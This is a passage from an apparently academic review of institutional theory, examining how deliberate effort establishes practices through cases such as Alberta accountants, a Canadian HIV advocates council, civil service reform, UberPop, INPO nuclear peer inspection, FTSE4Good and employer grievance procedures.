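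The profession's leaders still made economic arguments. The institutes wrote of "fierce" competition, and in 1993, after a recession, a national task force called multidisciplinary practice a "necessary and commendable" response to hard times and new competitors. In general, the leaders used economic conditions to show that the profession had a problem and professional values to show that the remedy was acceptable. In 1996 another task force completed the argument when it described the core of the profession as objectivity, integrity and service rather than a particular body of knowledge. On this view, an accountant who advised on staffing was still doing what accountants had always done. Both institutes endorsed the idea within a year.

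It is harder to establish how much the argument achieved. The large firms had moved into consulting before anyone explained to the profession why it was needed, and smaller firms lost nothing by letting them. The researchers describe the opposition as modest and most members as indifferent, and they attribute some of the pressure to the recession and technological change. The Rainbow Report complicates their explanation of the 1981 failure, because it described a problem in urgent terms and also left many Alberta accountants unmoved. Describing a problem may persuade people only once they have begun to experience it.

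The institutes' training also changed much less than their speeches. The Alberta institute ran six short courses on management topics in 1990 and eight in 1997. Outside the profession, the large firms failed to convince Arthur Levitt, chair of the American securities regulator, that multidisciplinary practices were a good idea. Hardy and Maguire, in *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields* (2016), write that the accountants' change of organizational form ultimately failed. The Alberta study is therefore good evidence of how leaders build a case that their own profession will endorse, but much weaker evidence that such a case produces a lasting institution.

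### HIV treatment advocates and drug companies

The accountants had an established profession with compulsory membership, official publications and values that nearly everyone claimed to share. People in a new field have none of these. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in Emerging Fields* (Maguire, Hardy and Lawrence, 2004) examines one such field, the groups that dealt with HIV and AIDS treatment in Canada in the 1990s.

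At first, doctors could neither explain nor treat AIDS. Patients, many of them gay men, organized to demand research and drugs, and some became experts in clinical trials. Drug companies wanted their advice but also feared them. One employee worried that if his company made a mistake, activists would "chain themselves to our doors". Companies consulted individual patients informally, and nobody had settled who could speak for the rest.

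In October 1995 one company called a meeting to set up its own advisory board of patients and community groups. Two participants, whom the researchers call Roberts and Turner, argued for a single national body that would advise every company. Community groups agreed on its structure in June 1996, and the Canadian Treatment Advocates Council began work in February 1997. By 2000, the researchers write, it had become unthinkable for a company to bring a new HIV drug to market without consulting the community.

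The researchers drew on 29 interviews, as well as minutes, private correspondence and observation of meetings. They had unusually close knowledge of the events, since one had helped found a large HIV/AIDS fundraising organization and another had facilitated some of the early meetings. They identified ten arguments for the council and the audiences that Roberts and Turner meant each one to persuade. Six of them show the range:

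| Argument for a single council | Intended audience |
|---|---|
| There are too few advocates to staff a separate board for every company | Treatment advocates and companies |
| Companies can pay for one board instead of ten | Companies |
| Community groups, not companies, will choose the representatives | The community, treatment advocates and companies |
| Companies will have to answer for their drugs after approval | Treatment advocates and activists |
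| The community will gain power over the industry | The community |
| Working together will build trust | The community and companies |

Anyone who believed all six arguments would expect the council to be cheap for the companies and to give patients more power over them. These aims could conflict, but each audience had at least one good reason to want the council and did not have to accept every argument.

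Bargaining, rather than argument, settled who would sit on the council. At a meeting in spring 1996, a draft that gave seats to regions was dropped after half an hour of discussion. Turner wanted equal seats for the provinces, but he estimated that 85 or 90 percent of people with HIV lived in the big cities. He offered the patient organizations of Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver one guaranteed seat each, and in return they accepted seats for the ten provinces. Similar bargains brought in hemophiliacs, women, Indigenous people and the activist group AIDS Action Now!, whose members might otherwise have attacked the council from outside.

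Maguire and colleagues count this bargaining as part of theorizing. They say Roberts and Turner were spelling out "political chains of cause and effect", in which a group that supported the council would get a seat and one that opposed it would lose influence. This stretches the concept a long way, because if every deal that wins support counts as theorizing, theorizing will almost always precede success. Trading seats for support seems closer to what Lawrence and Suddaby call defining, which sets the rules of membership. It is clearer to say that the council needed both theorizing and defining.

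Roberts and Turner were also unusually acceptable to both patients and companies. Other patients trusted them because both were openly gay, HIV-positive volunteers in senior positions at patient organizations, and companies preferred dealing with consumers of their products to dealing with protesters. *Identity and collaborative strategy in the Canadian HIV/AIDS treatment domain* (Maguire and Hardy, 2005), a companion study of the same case, found that such champions identified with their own side while setting themselves apart from its core members. Still, acceptability can't be the whole explanation. The 2004 study scores 29 participants on nine attributes that gave people standing in the field. Roberts had all nine and Turner had eight, but two other participants matched those scores and neither led the effort.

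### What a new field demands

Accountants could justify consulting by appealing to values their profession already held. In the HIV field, the companies valued efficiency and the activists valued confrontation, so Roberts and Turner had to satisfy both at once. The council published audited accounts and annual reports for the companies. Its newsletters regularly covered protests it had joined, which reassured activists that it was not too friendly with industry. Maguire and colleagues conclude that shared norms in an emerging field develop around a new practice after people adopt it, whereas advocates in a mature field can draw on existing norms before adoption.

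Greenwood and his co-authors had similarly predicted that theorizing would be harder in a divided community, and that the arguments would vary with the setting. State regulators would write about diligence and reasonableness, businesses about whether an idea is technically sound, and professionals about their values.

The timing, however, doesn't fit the idea that division slows the work. The HIV groups went from a first meeting to a working council in 16 months, while the accountants took about 16 years to go from their first committee report to full endorsement. But the HIV groups had an urgency the accountants lacked, because advocates were ill and some had died, and founding one organization is a smaller task than redefining a profession. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the age of the field.

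A young industry will usually look more like the HIV field. Makers of bicycle batteries, for example, have no long-established professional values to appeal to. They would need to talk to insurers about claims and to fire services about rescue, and they might have to offer the smallest manufacturers a seat on the committee that chooses the nail used in the test.

### Persuasive accounts and correct ones

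Neither study tests whether the causal claims were true. The HIV researchers checked that each audience accepted the arguments, but not, for example, whether the council's members were more independent than patients a company had picked. Their independence was uncertain because drug companies provided much of the council's money. The sociologists Schneiberg and Clemens argue that to make a stronger case for institutional theory, researchers must not only count who adopts what but also examine how people contest and justify alternatives. Both Canadian studies do this well, but following a debate in detail doesn't necessarily show which side was right.

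An explanation of why a practice is needed and works spreads when people find it plausible, trust the person giving it and have a problem that the practice is supposed to solve. It is correct only if each step in it is true, however many people believe it. A practice may work even if the theory behind it is false. Many Victorian reformers thought that foul air caused cholera, and their campaign to remove the smell helped get London's sewers built. The sewers worked because they kept sewage out of the drinking water, which had been spreading the disease.

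Leaders of the accounting profession claimed, without much testing, that accountants would stay objective whatever services they sold, because objectivity was part of who they were. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, the United States Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audited. Legislators evidently no longer thought that professional values were enough protection, although one scandal can't prove that consulting fees corrupted the audit.

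Results sometimes correct a bad theory. Hardy and Maguire note that evidence of a new practice's effectiveness, such as favorable market feedback, encourages others to adopt it. This works best when results are quick and easy to see, but the results of safety practices are often slow and hard to see. For example, a small manufacturer might have 20,000 batteries in use, each with a one in 100,000 chance of catching fire in a given year. It would average 0.2 fires a year and have none in about 82 percent of years. If the nail test halved the risk, the manufacturer would have none in about 90 percent of years. Whether or not the test works, the owner will mostly see years without fires and will probably credit the test.

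An industry with ten million such batteries would expect 100 fires a year without the test and 50 with it. If the manufacturers pooled their records, anyone could see the difference. They would also need to compare firms that ran the test with similar firms that did not, because better chargers might have reduced fires everywhere. But once buyers believe in the test, manufacturers have little reason to collect this data, and advocates whose theory has been accepted may even prefer not to know whether it is right.

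### Whether vagueness helps

An advocate can avoid some objections by keeping the explanation of a new practice vague. Roberts told the researchers that there was "never any one single right solution", and he and Turner presented the council as a flexible answer to several problems, so each group could picture the version it wanted.

Vagueness did not help the Alberta committee of 1981, however, which recommended a kind of firm it had not defined. The difference may be that Roberts and Turner, though they left the design open, were specific about the problems. Sick volunteers could not attend ten boards, and companies did not want to pay for them. The committee left its readers unsure what it was proposing and why they needed it.

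Roberts and Turner also became specific when it mattered. The groups agreed that the council would have 19 voting members, three-quarters of them people living with HIV, so anyone could check compliance by counting. The accountants' leaders became less specific, defining their profession by service, objectivity and expertise. Firms of every size could easily agree to this definition because none had to give up any line of work, but for the same reason, accountants could no longer use it to decide which services to refuse.

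Vagueness about the reasons for a rule does less harm than vagueness about what it requires. Battery makers could disagree about whether the nail test is mainly for saving lives or avoiding recalls and still all test 299 cells from each batch. If they agree only to "confirm that cells are safe under abuse", every manufacturer can sign immediately, including one whose only test is to tap a single cell with a mallet. Competitors may suspect that manufacturer of cheating, but they will have trouble showing that it broke the agreement.

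While nobody knows how many cells to test, manufacturers could agree on a provisional number and a date to review it. An exact number fixed too early could commit the whole industry to a useless procedure, because manufacturers who had bought the equipment for it would resist a change. Loose wording also avoids that risk, and the promise about abuse would probably attract more signatures, but an inspector could check whether manufacturers were following the provisional number.

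## When a practice counts as established, and how far deliberate effort explains it

If every battery maker destroys 299 cells from each batch in the nail test this year, an inspector can confirm that they are all keeping to the agreement. But this doesn't show that the test has become an institution, because the makers may all stop next year when money is short. To judge whether it has, researchers need to know how people regard the test and what firms do when it becomes inconvenient. They need further evidence to credit anyone's campaign with the result.

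### From one firm's habit to an industry's routine

Tolbert and Zucker (1994) objected that most researchers treated a practice as either institutionalized or not. They instead described three phases in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, a working paper better known in its 1996 handbook version.

In the first phase, habitualization, an organization works out a response to a recurring problem and writes it into its procedures. Others with the same problem may copy the response or invent it themselves, but nobody thinks they have to. Adopters are few and similar to one another, their versions of the practice differ, and outsiders hardly know it exists. Tolbert and Zucker's examples include directors of electronic communications and departments of poultry science. Such arrangements sometimes end when the person in charge of them leaves.

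In the second phase, objectification, decision-makers adopt the practice because they have come to agree that it is worth having. They may reach this view by watching competitors try it. Champions, often people with a material stake in the practice, may also persuade them by theorizing it. Adopters now vary widely, but their versions of the practice grow more alike. Quality circles, in which small groups of workers meet to solve production problems, were in this phase in the 1990s. Many practices that reach this phase turn out to be fads.

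The last phase is sedimentation. Nearly every organization the advocates had in mind follows the practice, and it continues as staff change. Newcomers who never heard the original arguments take it for granted. Tolbert and Zucker thought a practice was likely to reach this phase only if few people resisted it, advocates kept promoting it, and it was strongly associated with the results people wanted. A weak association might be enough if the advocates stayed active.

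In a 1977 laboratory experiment, Zucker studied why newcomers accept such facts. Participants sat in a dark room and judged how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but a still light seems to drift in the dark, so people rely heavily on one another's answers. Some participants thought they were simply working with another person, while others thought they belonged to an organization in which that person held an official position. The more official the setting, the more readily participants passed the first person's judgments on to newcomers, kept to them later and resisted attempts to change them. A title was enough to make an arbitrary judgment persist, at least among strangers over a short period.

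The six stages of change in *Theorizing Change* cover the same ground but start earlier:

| Stage | What happens | Tolbert and Zucker's phase |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitating jolt | Social upheaval, new technology or new regulation unsettles a field | None |
| Deinstitutionalization | New or newly powerful actors disturb the old consensus | None |
| Preinstitutionalization | Organizations look separately for solutions that work | Habitualization |
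| Theorization | Advocates describe a general failing and justify a remedy | Objectification |
| Diffusion | Adoption spreads as people agree that the remedy is useful | Objectification |
| Reinstitutionalization | People take the new practice for granted | Sedimentation |

The stages without a counterpart matter most in old fields, where a new practice has to replace an existing one. Battery makers who have never tested for fires have no existing practice to replace. The two schemes also differ about theorizing. Greenwood and his co-authors place it before diffusion, while Tolbert and Zucker allow agreement to form without it, as managers watch what other firms do. If Tolbert and Zucker are right, a practice can spread widely without anyone campaigning for it.

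No phase is permanent. Tolbert and Zucker gave university tenure, drinks on airplane flights and the office memo as examples of fully institutionalized practices in the United States. Email has since replaced most memos, and some airlines now charge for drinks. This fits their view that an established practice usually declines only after a major change in its surroundings, such as a new technology. They cite the decline of school health officers in California after vaccines became available.

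### Signs that a practice has taken hold

An observer can start by looking at which firms adopt the practice. In the early years of the nail test, only makers of the most densely packed cells would use it, since their cells burn most fiercely. If makers of much safer cells later adopt it too, they must have a reason other than fire risk. But that reason could be that a single powerful customer demands the test from every supplier. Tolbert and Zucker therefore advise researchers to test institutional theory where nobody can compel adoption by law or by withholding essential resources.

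The reasons adopters give also change. An early adopter might say, "We had two fires last year." A later one might say that any serious manufacturer runs the test, and an engineer new to the industry might not understand why anyone would ask. Tolbert and Zucker suggest asking people directly whether they think a practice is necessary and how certain they are. For earlier periods, researchers can look for the same shift in trade magazines and meeting minutes. People are poor at reporting their own motives, so it helps to compare what they say with what they wrote at the time and what they did.

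Another sign that a practice is established is that managers have to justify stopping it rather than spending money on it. If no one complains when a firm drops the nail test, the practice may still be established, because people may not have noticed.

The hardest thing to observe in a young industry is whether a practice outlives its founders and its first crisis. For the nail test, that would mean the engineer who started it leaves and her successor keeps it going in a year when the company is losing money. In an industry five years old, researchers usually cannot tell whether a practice is secure or firms have not yet had a reason to drop it, even if every firm has adopted it.

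A practice can also fail across an industry without disappearing from every firm. Heusinkveld and Benders (2012), in *On sedimentation in management fashion*, argue that elements of an old fashion may remain in organizations and affect later attempts at change. A manufacturer that abandoned the nail test would still have technicians who know how to handle burning cells, so the next safety test would be easier to adopt.

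### Civil service reform in American cities

In the late nineteenth century, party organizations in many American cities gave municipal jobs to their supporters. Reformers wanted cities to hire by examination and to stop dismissing employees for political reasons. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) traced the spread of these civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. New York, Massachusetts and Ohio required their cities to adopt the rules, while cities in other states could decide for themselves. This difference allowed the researchers to compare compulsory and voluntary adoption of the same rules.

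Where the state required civil service rules, cities of all kinds adopted them quickly. Elsewhere the rules spread gradually. Until about 1915, larger cities and those with more immigrants or a higher proportion of white-collar residents were more likely to adopt them voluntarily. Later these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities were dealing with their own particular problems, whereas the later ones adopted the rules because a proper city was by then expected to have them.

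Not everyone in the early cities had the same problem. Tolbert and Zucker noted in their later paper that many advocates of reform came from elite families who had lost their traditional hold on local office to political machines that immigrants supported. These institutional entrepreneurs had an obvious interest in examinations, which would make government more competent and also take jobs away from their opponents.

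The change around 1915 is good evidence that the reasons for adoption changed, but weaker evidence of what the new reasons were. Researchers infer that cities were seeking legitimacy partly because other explanations fail. By 1915 many of the large immigrant cities already had civil service rules, so the cities still without them may have been too similar for statistics to separate. Some late adopters may also have chosen the rules because they had seen them work elsewhere. And a city could adopt the rules on paper and still hire the mayor's friends. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* (Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer, 2019) lists the 1983 study among those that measured surface conformity but did not examine actual conduct.

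In the comparison between states, law seems to have brought change faster than persuasion, but reformers had campaigned for the state laws too. Their effort probably mattered in both groups of states, and it worked much faster where they persuaded a legislature than where they had to persuade one city after another.

### Why some management fashions last

Companies have adopted and then dropped many ideas that no law required. Researchers call such an idea a management fashion when consultants, publishers and "gurus" spread a short-lived belief that it is progress in management. Articles about it multiply, then tail off as managers find that it delivers less than they were promised. Yet a practice sometimes continues after people stop writing about it. For example, total quality management, a program for reducing defects that was very popular around 1990, permanently changed how many companies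 deal with quality.

Perkmann and Spicer (2008), in *How are management fashions institutionalized?*, examined 26 published studies to find out why management fashions become established. They sorted advocates' activities into political, technical and cultural work. These categories closely match Lawrence and Suddaby's three groups of work for creating institutions, which cover rules, understanding and values.

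Their best example of technical work is from the history of total quality management. During the boom, generalist consultants with little technical knowledge sold most of the advice. As the fashion declined, specialists made up more of the market and turned a vague philosophy into procedures that clients could follow. Committees also wrote quality management into an international standard, ISO 9000. In a clear case of mimicry, the designers of ISO 14000, a later standard for environmental management, kept close to ISO 9000's principles so that companies would accept the new standard more easily.

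During the Second World War, American personnel managers handled tasks that the government required, including pensions, unemployment insurance and safety regulations. These duties helped the profession avoid a decline after the war, and its members in turn kept up the practices that gave them work.

Perkmann and Spicer propose that a practice is more likely to last when its advocates combine several kinds of work and have different skills. A trade union, for example, can bargain but may not be able to design a training course, and a consultant may have the opposite problem. They also argue that an entrepreneur rarely achieves this alone. More often, many people contribute without a common plan, which they call "partaking", a term they take from the organizational scholar Silvia Dorado.

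These propositions are plausible, but the review could not test them. Perkmann and Spicer included studies of how companies came to adopt practices and excluded those that covered only the talk about management fashions. They had no comparison group of fashions that vanished, so they could not tell whether those had received less work or fewer kinds of work.

One study in their review does include a failure. Robert Cole compared small-group activities such as quality circles in Japan, Sweden and the United States. Japanese employers' organizations backed the idea, which let a national union of scientists and engineers take the lead in developing it. Swedish trade unions promoted it as good for their members. In the United States, the American Productivity Center tried to promote the practice but could not win over the industrial members of its own board. The practice had advocates in all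 three countries, but only in Japan and Sweden did it have the support of organizations that could get companies to take part.

### The argument for deliberate effort

The claim that institutional work explains why a practice became established depends on four premises:

1. Identifiable people tried to make the practice a norm.
2. It became a norm, by a standard that does not refer to their efforts.
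3. Other people adopted or kept it partly because of what the advocates did.
4. Without the advocates, it would not have become a norm, or would have done so much later or in a different form.

The last two are easy to confuse. A speech may persuade a manufacturer to adopt the nail test on Monday when its insurer was already going to demand it on Friday. The speech caused the adoption, but the industry would have looked the same a week later without it. Case studies are usually good at showing that advocates influenced somebody, but much less good at showing what would have happened without them.

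### How people can change what shapes them

The fourth premise holds only if advocates can change the institutions that shape them. Early institutional theory could not easily explain how they could, a difficulty sociologists call the problem of embedded agency.

One answer is that institutions sometimes lose influence, as when a sudden change such as a new technology makes familiar routines fail and people start looking for others. Another is that people belong to more than one field. An engineer who moves from cars to batteries knows that manufacturers can deliberately crash their own products to test them, which may never have occurred to her new colleagues.

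A firm's position in the field might also matter. Small firms that do badly under the current rules have less to lose, and in American radio broadcasting such firms promoted alternatives to the established practices. In Alberta, however, the largest accounting firms began the change. The radio case could be explained by outsiders feeling less bound by the rules, and the Alberta case by powerful insiders having wider contacts. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could account for a change started by almost any firm.

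People can change one institution while relying on others. *Theorizing Change* draws on the work of Petter Holm, who argued that people build new institutions on older ones. The nail test's advocates challenge how battery makers treat finished cells, but they take the laboratory, the written standard and the trade association for granted. This largely explains how deliberate change is possible. It also means the advocates deserve only part of the credit, since others built the institutions they used.

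Hokyu Hwang and Jeannette Colyvas raised a related objection in 2011, arguing that research on institutional work gives actors a privileged role and takes their existence for granted, although institutions also produce actors. For example, a company has a safety director because companies in many industries have come to think that they need one. Her job includes looking for certain problems and gives her the authority to propose a test. Explaining the test by her intentions leaves out how the job gave rise to them.

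A defender can reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Investigators can say that a dropped match started a forest fire without explaining where the match came from. This is fair if the fire wouldn't have started without that match. But if every battery company has a safety director looking for a test to propose, the first to propose one may have determined which test the industry uses but made little difference to whether it has one.

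### Concepts that cover too much

The definition of an institution is also a problem. Alvesson and colleagues complain that the term now covers everything from the handshake to the corporation. They count nine elements in one influential definition, including repetition, shared meaning and social order. A researcher who uses this definition cannot then discover that institutions produce social order, because social order is already part of it.

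Alvesson and colleagues also find circularity in writing about institutional work. Lawrence and Suddaby say that building identities, a form of institutional work, is central to creating institutions. When Alvesson and colleagues replace the technical terms with a definition from the same chapter, the claim becomes that organizing and establishing procedure is central to creating organized, established procedures. They also question the chapter's example of a museum whose employees learned to think of themselves as working in a business, because a new identity is not a new procedure. They suggest calling work that disrupts an institution "unwork", since it hardly establishes anything.

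The charge of circularity is partly unfair, because Lawrence and Suddaby's main definition also covers campaigns that fail. But the reasoning does become circular when a researcher starts from a successful practice and labels whatever its supporters did as institutional work. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand what counts as effort and what counts as success. For example, someone could check, and possibly disprove, the claim that the trade association trained 400 technicians and that twice as many firms were running the test three years later.

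Alvesson and colleagues suggest a moratorium on the word "institution", so that researchers would have to say whether they mean a myth, a procedure or firms growing alike. This would make many articles clearer, but the word seems worth keeping if writers use it only for practices that are awkward to abandon.

They also cite Matthew Kraatz, who thinks that the newer research repeats the work of Philip Selznick, a mid-century sociologist of organizations, but leaves out his attention to unintended consequences. This omission matters for any claim about deliberate effort, because a practice that advocates set out to establish may last for reasons they never had in mind. For example, a nail test might survive mainly because it slows foreign competitors.

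### Studying only the successes

Like the studies of electric light and sustainability reports, most research starts from practices that caught on, which may make deliberate effort look more effective than it is. Suppose that advocates campaign for 80 out of 100 new practices, and that 20 of the 80 become norms. Of the 20 practices without a campaign, 5 become norms. The success rate is 25 percent in both groups, so the campaigns made no difference. But a researcher who studies only the 25 successes will find a campaign behind 20 of them, and could conclude that campaigns work.

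A practice can also become universal without a campaign. Tolbert and Zucker refer to economists' models in which people decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. Suppose the nail test is useless, but a maker who tries it privately gets the wrong impression one time in three. Makers start out thinking the test is as likely to be useful as not, and each follows its own impression when the evidence is balanced. If the first two adopt the test, the third will adopt it even after a discouraging trial, because two good impressions outweigh one bad one, and every later maker will adopt it for the same reason.

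There is a 1/9 chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two makers are both misled, and a 4/9 chance that both correctly judge the test useless. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two makers start afresh. The chance that the whole industry ends up with the useless test is therefore (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five, even though nobody tried to establish it. The agreement would be fragile, though, because it rests on two private trials, and one well-publicized experiment could end it. Advocates might therefore matter less for spreading a practice than for keeping it once doubts appear.

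Studying single cases closely can still provide some evidence about what would have happened without the advocates. In the Canadian HIV field, Roberts and Turner's effort very probably explains why patients got one national council instead of a separate board for each company. Their effort less clearly explains why companies consulted patients at all, since the companies had begun doing so earlier.

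### Uber in the Netherlands

Failed attempts show that deliberate effort alone is not always enough to establish a practice. In 2014 Uber launched UberPop in Amsterdam, a service in which people drove passengers in their own cars without the taxi licenses that Dutch law required. Uber kept the service running while it pushed for a change in the law. A Dutch court ruled against UberPop that December, and Uber withdrew it in November 2015.

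Skilled and well-funded work is evidently not enough to create an institution. Uber had far more money than most institutional entrepreneurs. It could argue that passengers' ratings and electronic trip records did the job of a license, and the word "ride-sharing" made a commercial service sound like giving a neighbor a lift. Yet Pelzer and colleagues describe a campaign that left the basic licensing requirement in place.

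Uber may well have failed because it chose the wrong time and place. But if researchers identify the right time and place only after they know the result, their theory will fit every success and every failure. They would have to say in advance when a campaign will succeed or fail. For example, they might predict that it will fail when officials can enforce the old rule and the newcomer's allies cannot change it. A single failure can't test such a prediction or show that effort is unnecessary, because practices that did become norms may still have needed it.

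Uber stayed in the Netherlands with licensed drivers, and ordering a taxi through a phone app became normal there, including among customers of established taxi companies. The app fitted the existing law and let people see where their car was. Uber promoted both practices in the same cities in the same years, so the amount of effort probably doesn't explain why only one lasted.

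## How voluntary rules come to bind

The Dutch court that stopped UberPop was enforcing a statute, but no court can order a firm to continue a voluntary practice. The firm can stop unless someone penalizes it for stopping. The penalty may come from a competitor, an insurer, a company that compiles share indexes, a judge, or a government department that awards grants. Penalties range from losing a logo on an annual report to losing the insurance a plant needs to operate.

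### Peers and insurers: American nuclear plants

In March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there recognized the problem in time, but nobody passed the lesson on.

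By December the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to collect such lessons and inspect their plants. The title of Rees's 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to managers' belief that another serious accident anywhere might close every reactor in the country. A careless company could therefore ruin a well-run company hundreds of miles away. Rees calls the resulting arrangement communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry hold one another to a shared morality, and he judges it a surprising success.

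An inspection team spends about two weeks at a plant. Some of its members are on loan from other utilities, so a shift supervisor may be observed by a shift supervisor from another state. The team reports to the company's chief executive, and the institute grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The institute does not publish the grades, but its president has shown them, company by company, at a yearly meeting of chief executives. Those with poor grades are thus exposed to the peers whose plants they are endangering.

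Poor grades from the institute can affect a plant's insurance premiums as well as embarrass its owner. Federal rules require every reactor owner to carry property insurance, usually bought from a mutual insurer that the utilities own, and this insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, membership is effectively mandatory, because a plant needs insurance to keep its license.

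Devanney also argues that insurance brought the utilities together. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors share the cost when damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability coverage. This surely gave them an interest in one another's conduct. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, a small sum compared with the cost of a plant. Fear that the government would close the whole industry was probably the stronger motive.

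That fear depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how much the institute needed the NRC. The institute had privately criticized the plant's management for years, but the company had changed little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then sent the company a severe assessment of its senior managers, and within months both the president and the chairman had left. Peer pressure alone had failed against a company that was willing to be embarrassed, but the directors took their peers' opinion seriously once the reactors were idle and losing money.

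In 1985 the NRC in turn relied largely on the institute's accreditation program for training plant staff, instead of writing its own rule. A federal appeals court decided in 1990 that Congress had wanted binding requirements, and the NRC issued a training regulation in 1993. This was codification, the writing of a voluntary practice into law, although the institute continued to accredit the programs. The two bodies still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States reports on its plants to other countries under a treaty.

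Plants did become more reliable. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and about once a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and every owner also wanted to sell more electricity. The institute has also missed serious problems. Neither it nor the NRC noticed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

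Outsiders can't easily check the institute's work, because its reports are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold from a campaign group some reports that the institute had voluntarily given the agency. The institute's defenders argue, plausibly, that operators would stop admitting mistakes if the public could read about them. But confidentiality leaves the public to judge the institute by its results.

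Few industries could copy this arrangement. There were only a few dozen nuclear utilities, and most had a regional monopoly, so they could share what they knew without helping a competitor. They also had a regulator that could shut them down. The American chemical industry, which had many more firms and no such regulator behind its program, tried something similar in the 1980s with much weaker results. Bicycle battery makers would be closer to the chemical makers, because a fire in one company's battery might frighten customers away from electric bicycles, but it might also lead them to buy from a competitor.

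### Investors: the FTSE4Good index

Unlike the utilities, which had to stay in their institute, companies can manage without a place in a share index for responsible businesses, yet many have worked hard to keep one. In 2001 FTSE, a London firm that compiles share indexes, launched FTSE4Good, a list of companies that meet criteria on the environment, human rights and other social matters. It was meant for investors who wanted to hold shares in such companies or compare their returns with the wider market.

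Slager, Gond and Moon (2012), in *Standardization as Institutional Work*, traced how the FTSE4Good index became a standard of good conduct. They conducted 35 interviews, 20 of them with managers of companies that were or had been in the index. They also read more than 600 pages of documents from its governing committee, and one of the researchers spent about 12 weeks at FTSE over three years.

FTSE first copied the rules for the new index, such as how large a company must be and how easily its shares must trade, from its ordinary indexes, so fund managers already knew how to use it. Then, like the designers of sustainability reporting, it departed from its financial model where the subject required it. An ordinary index committee consists of investors and financial experts, but this one also included members from campaign groups and specialists in corporate responsibility.

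Companies cared about the list immediately. When the supermarket chain Tesco and the Royal Bank of Scotland failed to get on it in July 2001, both told the press they were in talks to find out why. Others phoned members of the committee. FTSE sent each included company a yearly certificate and let it use the index's logo. One Japanese company had the logo carved in stone at its headquarters.

FTSE could therefore threaten companies with removal. In 2002 its committee planned to tighten the environmental and human rights criteria and to add criteria on labor and bribery within five years. When the new environmental criteria arrived in 2003, more than half the companies in the index were at risk of deletion. FTSE hired staff to help them. An outside research firm, EIRIS, told each company whether it met the criteria, and FTSE's own team then explained what the company had to change. An employee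 called this a "good cop/bad cop" routine. Companies that showed they were working towards the criteria got more time.

One manager who received a warning said that a company falling out of the index "would have to justify why". For that manager's company, at least, the index had become an institution. A manager at a leading company said that inclusion went largely unnoticed once everyone expected it. Both remarks fit a practice that people no longer examine and would notice mainly if it were missing.

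It is less clear that investors were responsible. Slager and colleagues interviewed FTSE's staff, committee members, consultants and company managers, but no investors. Responsible investment of every kind made up about 10 percent of managed assets in Europe and 12 percent in the United States in 2010, and much of that money was unconnected to this index. Managers may have feared what investors might think more than anything investors did. Managers also had their own uses for the index. A corporate responsibility manager could cite its criteria when a colleague asked why she needed so much data, or when she wanted senior managers to approve a new program.

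Campaign groups strengthened the index almost without meaning to. Some said at first that its criteria were too weak. As they saw how much companies valued membership, they began to appeal against the inclusion of particular companies, thereby conceding that membership was worth having. FTSE set up a formal process to hear these appeals.

FTSE could tighten its criteria only so far, because it wanted about half of the eligible companies to qualify. An index with very few companies is of little use to investors. Staff told outside experts that the criteria should represent good practice for many companies rather than the best practice of a few, and that no company should be deleted for missing one very ambitious indicator. From 2002 to 2007 FTSE added more companies than it deleted, even as the criteria grew stricter, so companies were evidently changing something to stay in. Slager and colleagues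 found that they disclosed more, collected more data and rewrote their policies and management systems. Interviews are better evidence of these changes than of whether the companies polluted less.

### Professions and courts: grievance procedures

FTSE wrote the criteria it enforced. Judges enforcing a statute are supposed to apply the legislature's rules, but the companies they judge may already have worked out what compliance involves.

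The United States Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin but gave them little idea of how to comply. Personnel managers proposed letting employees complain through an internal procedure with a written grievance, an investigation, a hearing and often an appeal. Meyer and Scott, with two co-authors, analyzed the spread of such procedures among nearly 300 American employers between 1955 and 1985. Their results favored the explanation that the government's vague demands left employers uncertain and the personnel profession told them how to respond. A firm's internal structure and its position in the labor market explained adoption less well.

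In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger compared claims in personnel journals with judges' decisions. The journals promised that a grievance procedure would keep disputes out of court and protect an employer that was sued, well before judges had done much to support this. The researchers call the promise a rational myth, a story about a sensible solution that people accept without much evidence. The promise was an example of theorizing, and the procedure was an example of mimicry because it copied the form of a trial, which judges were likely to find reassuring.

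Grievance procedures eventually did give employers legal protection. In 1986 the Supreme Court heard a harassment suit against a bank whose procedure told employees to complain first to their supervisor, although the plaintiff's supervisor was the man she accused. The Court held that merely having a procedure did not protect the bank, but added that a better one would have made its case much stronger. In two decisions in June 1998, it gave employers a defense against some claims of harassment by supervisors, available when the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure. After that, an employer that abolished its grievance procedure would give up this defense, so its lawyers had a strong reason to object.

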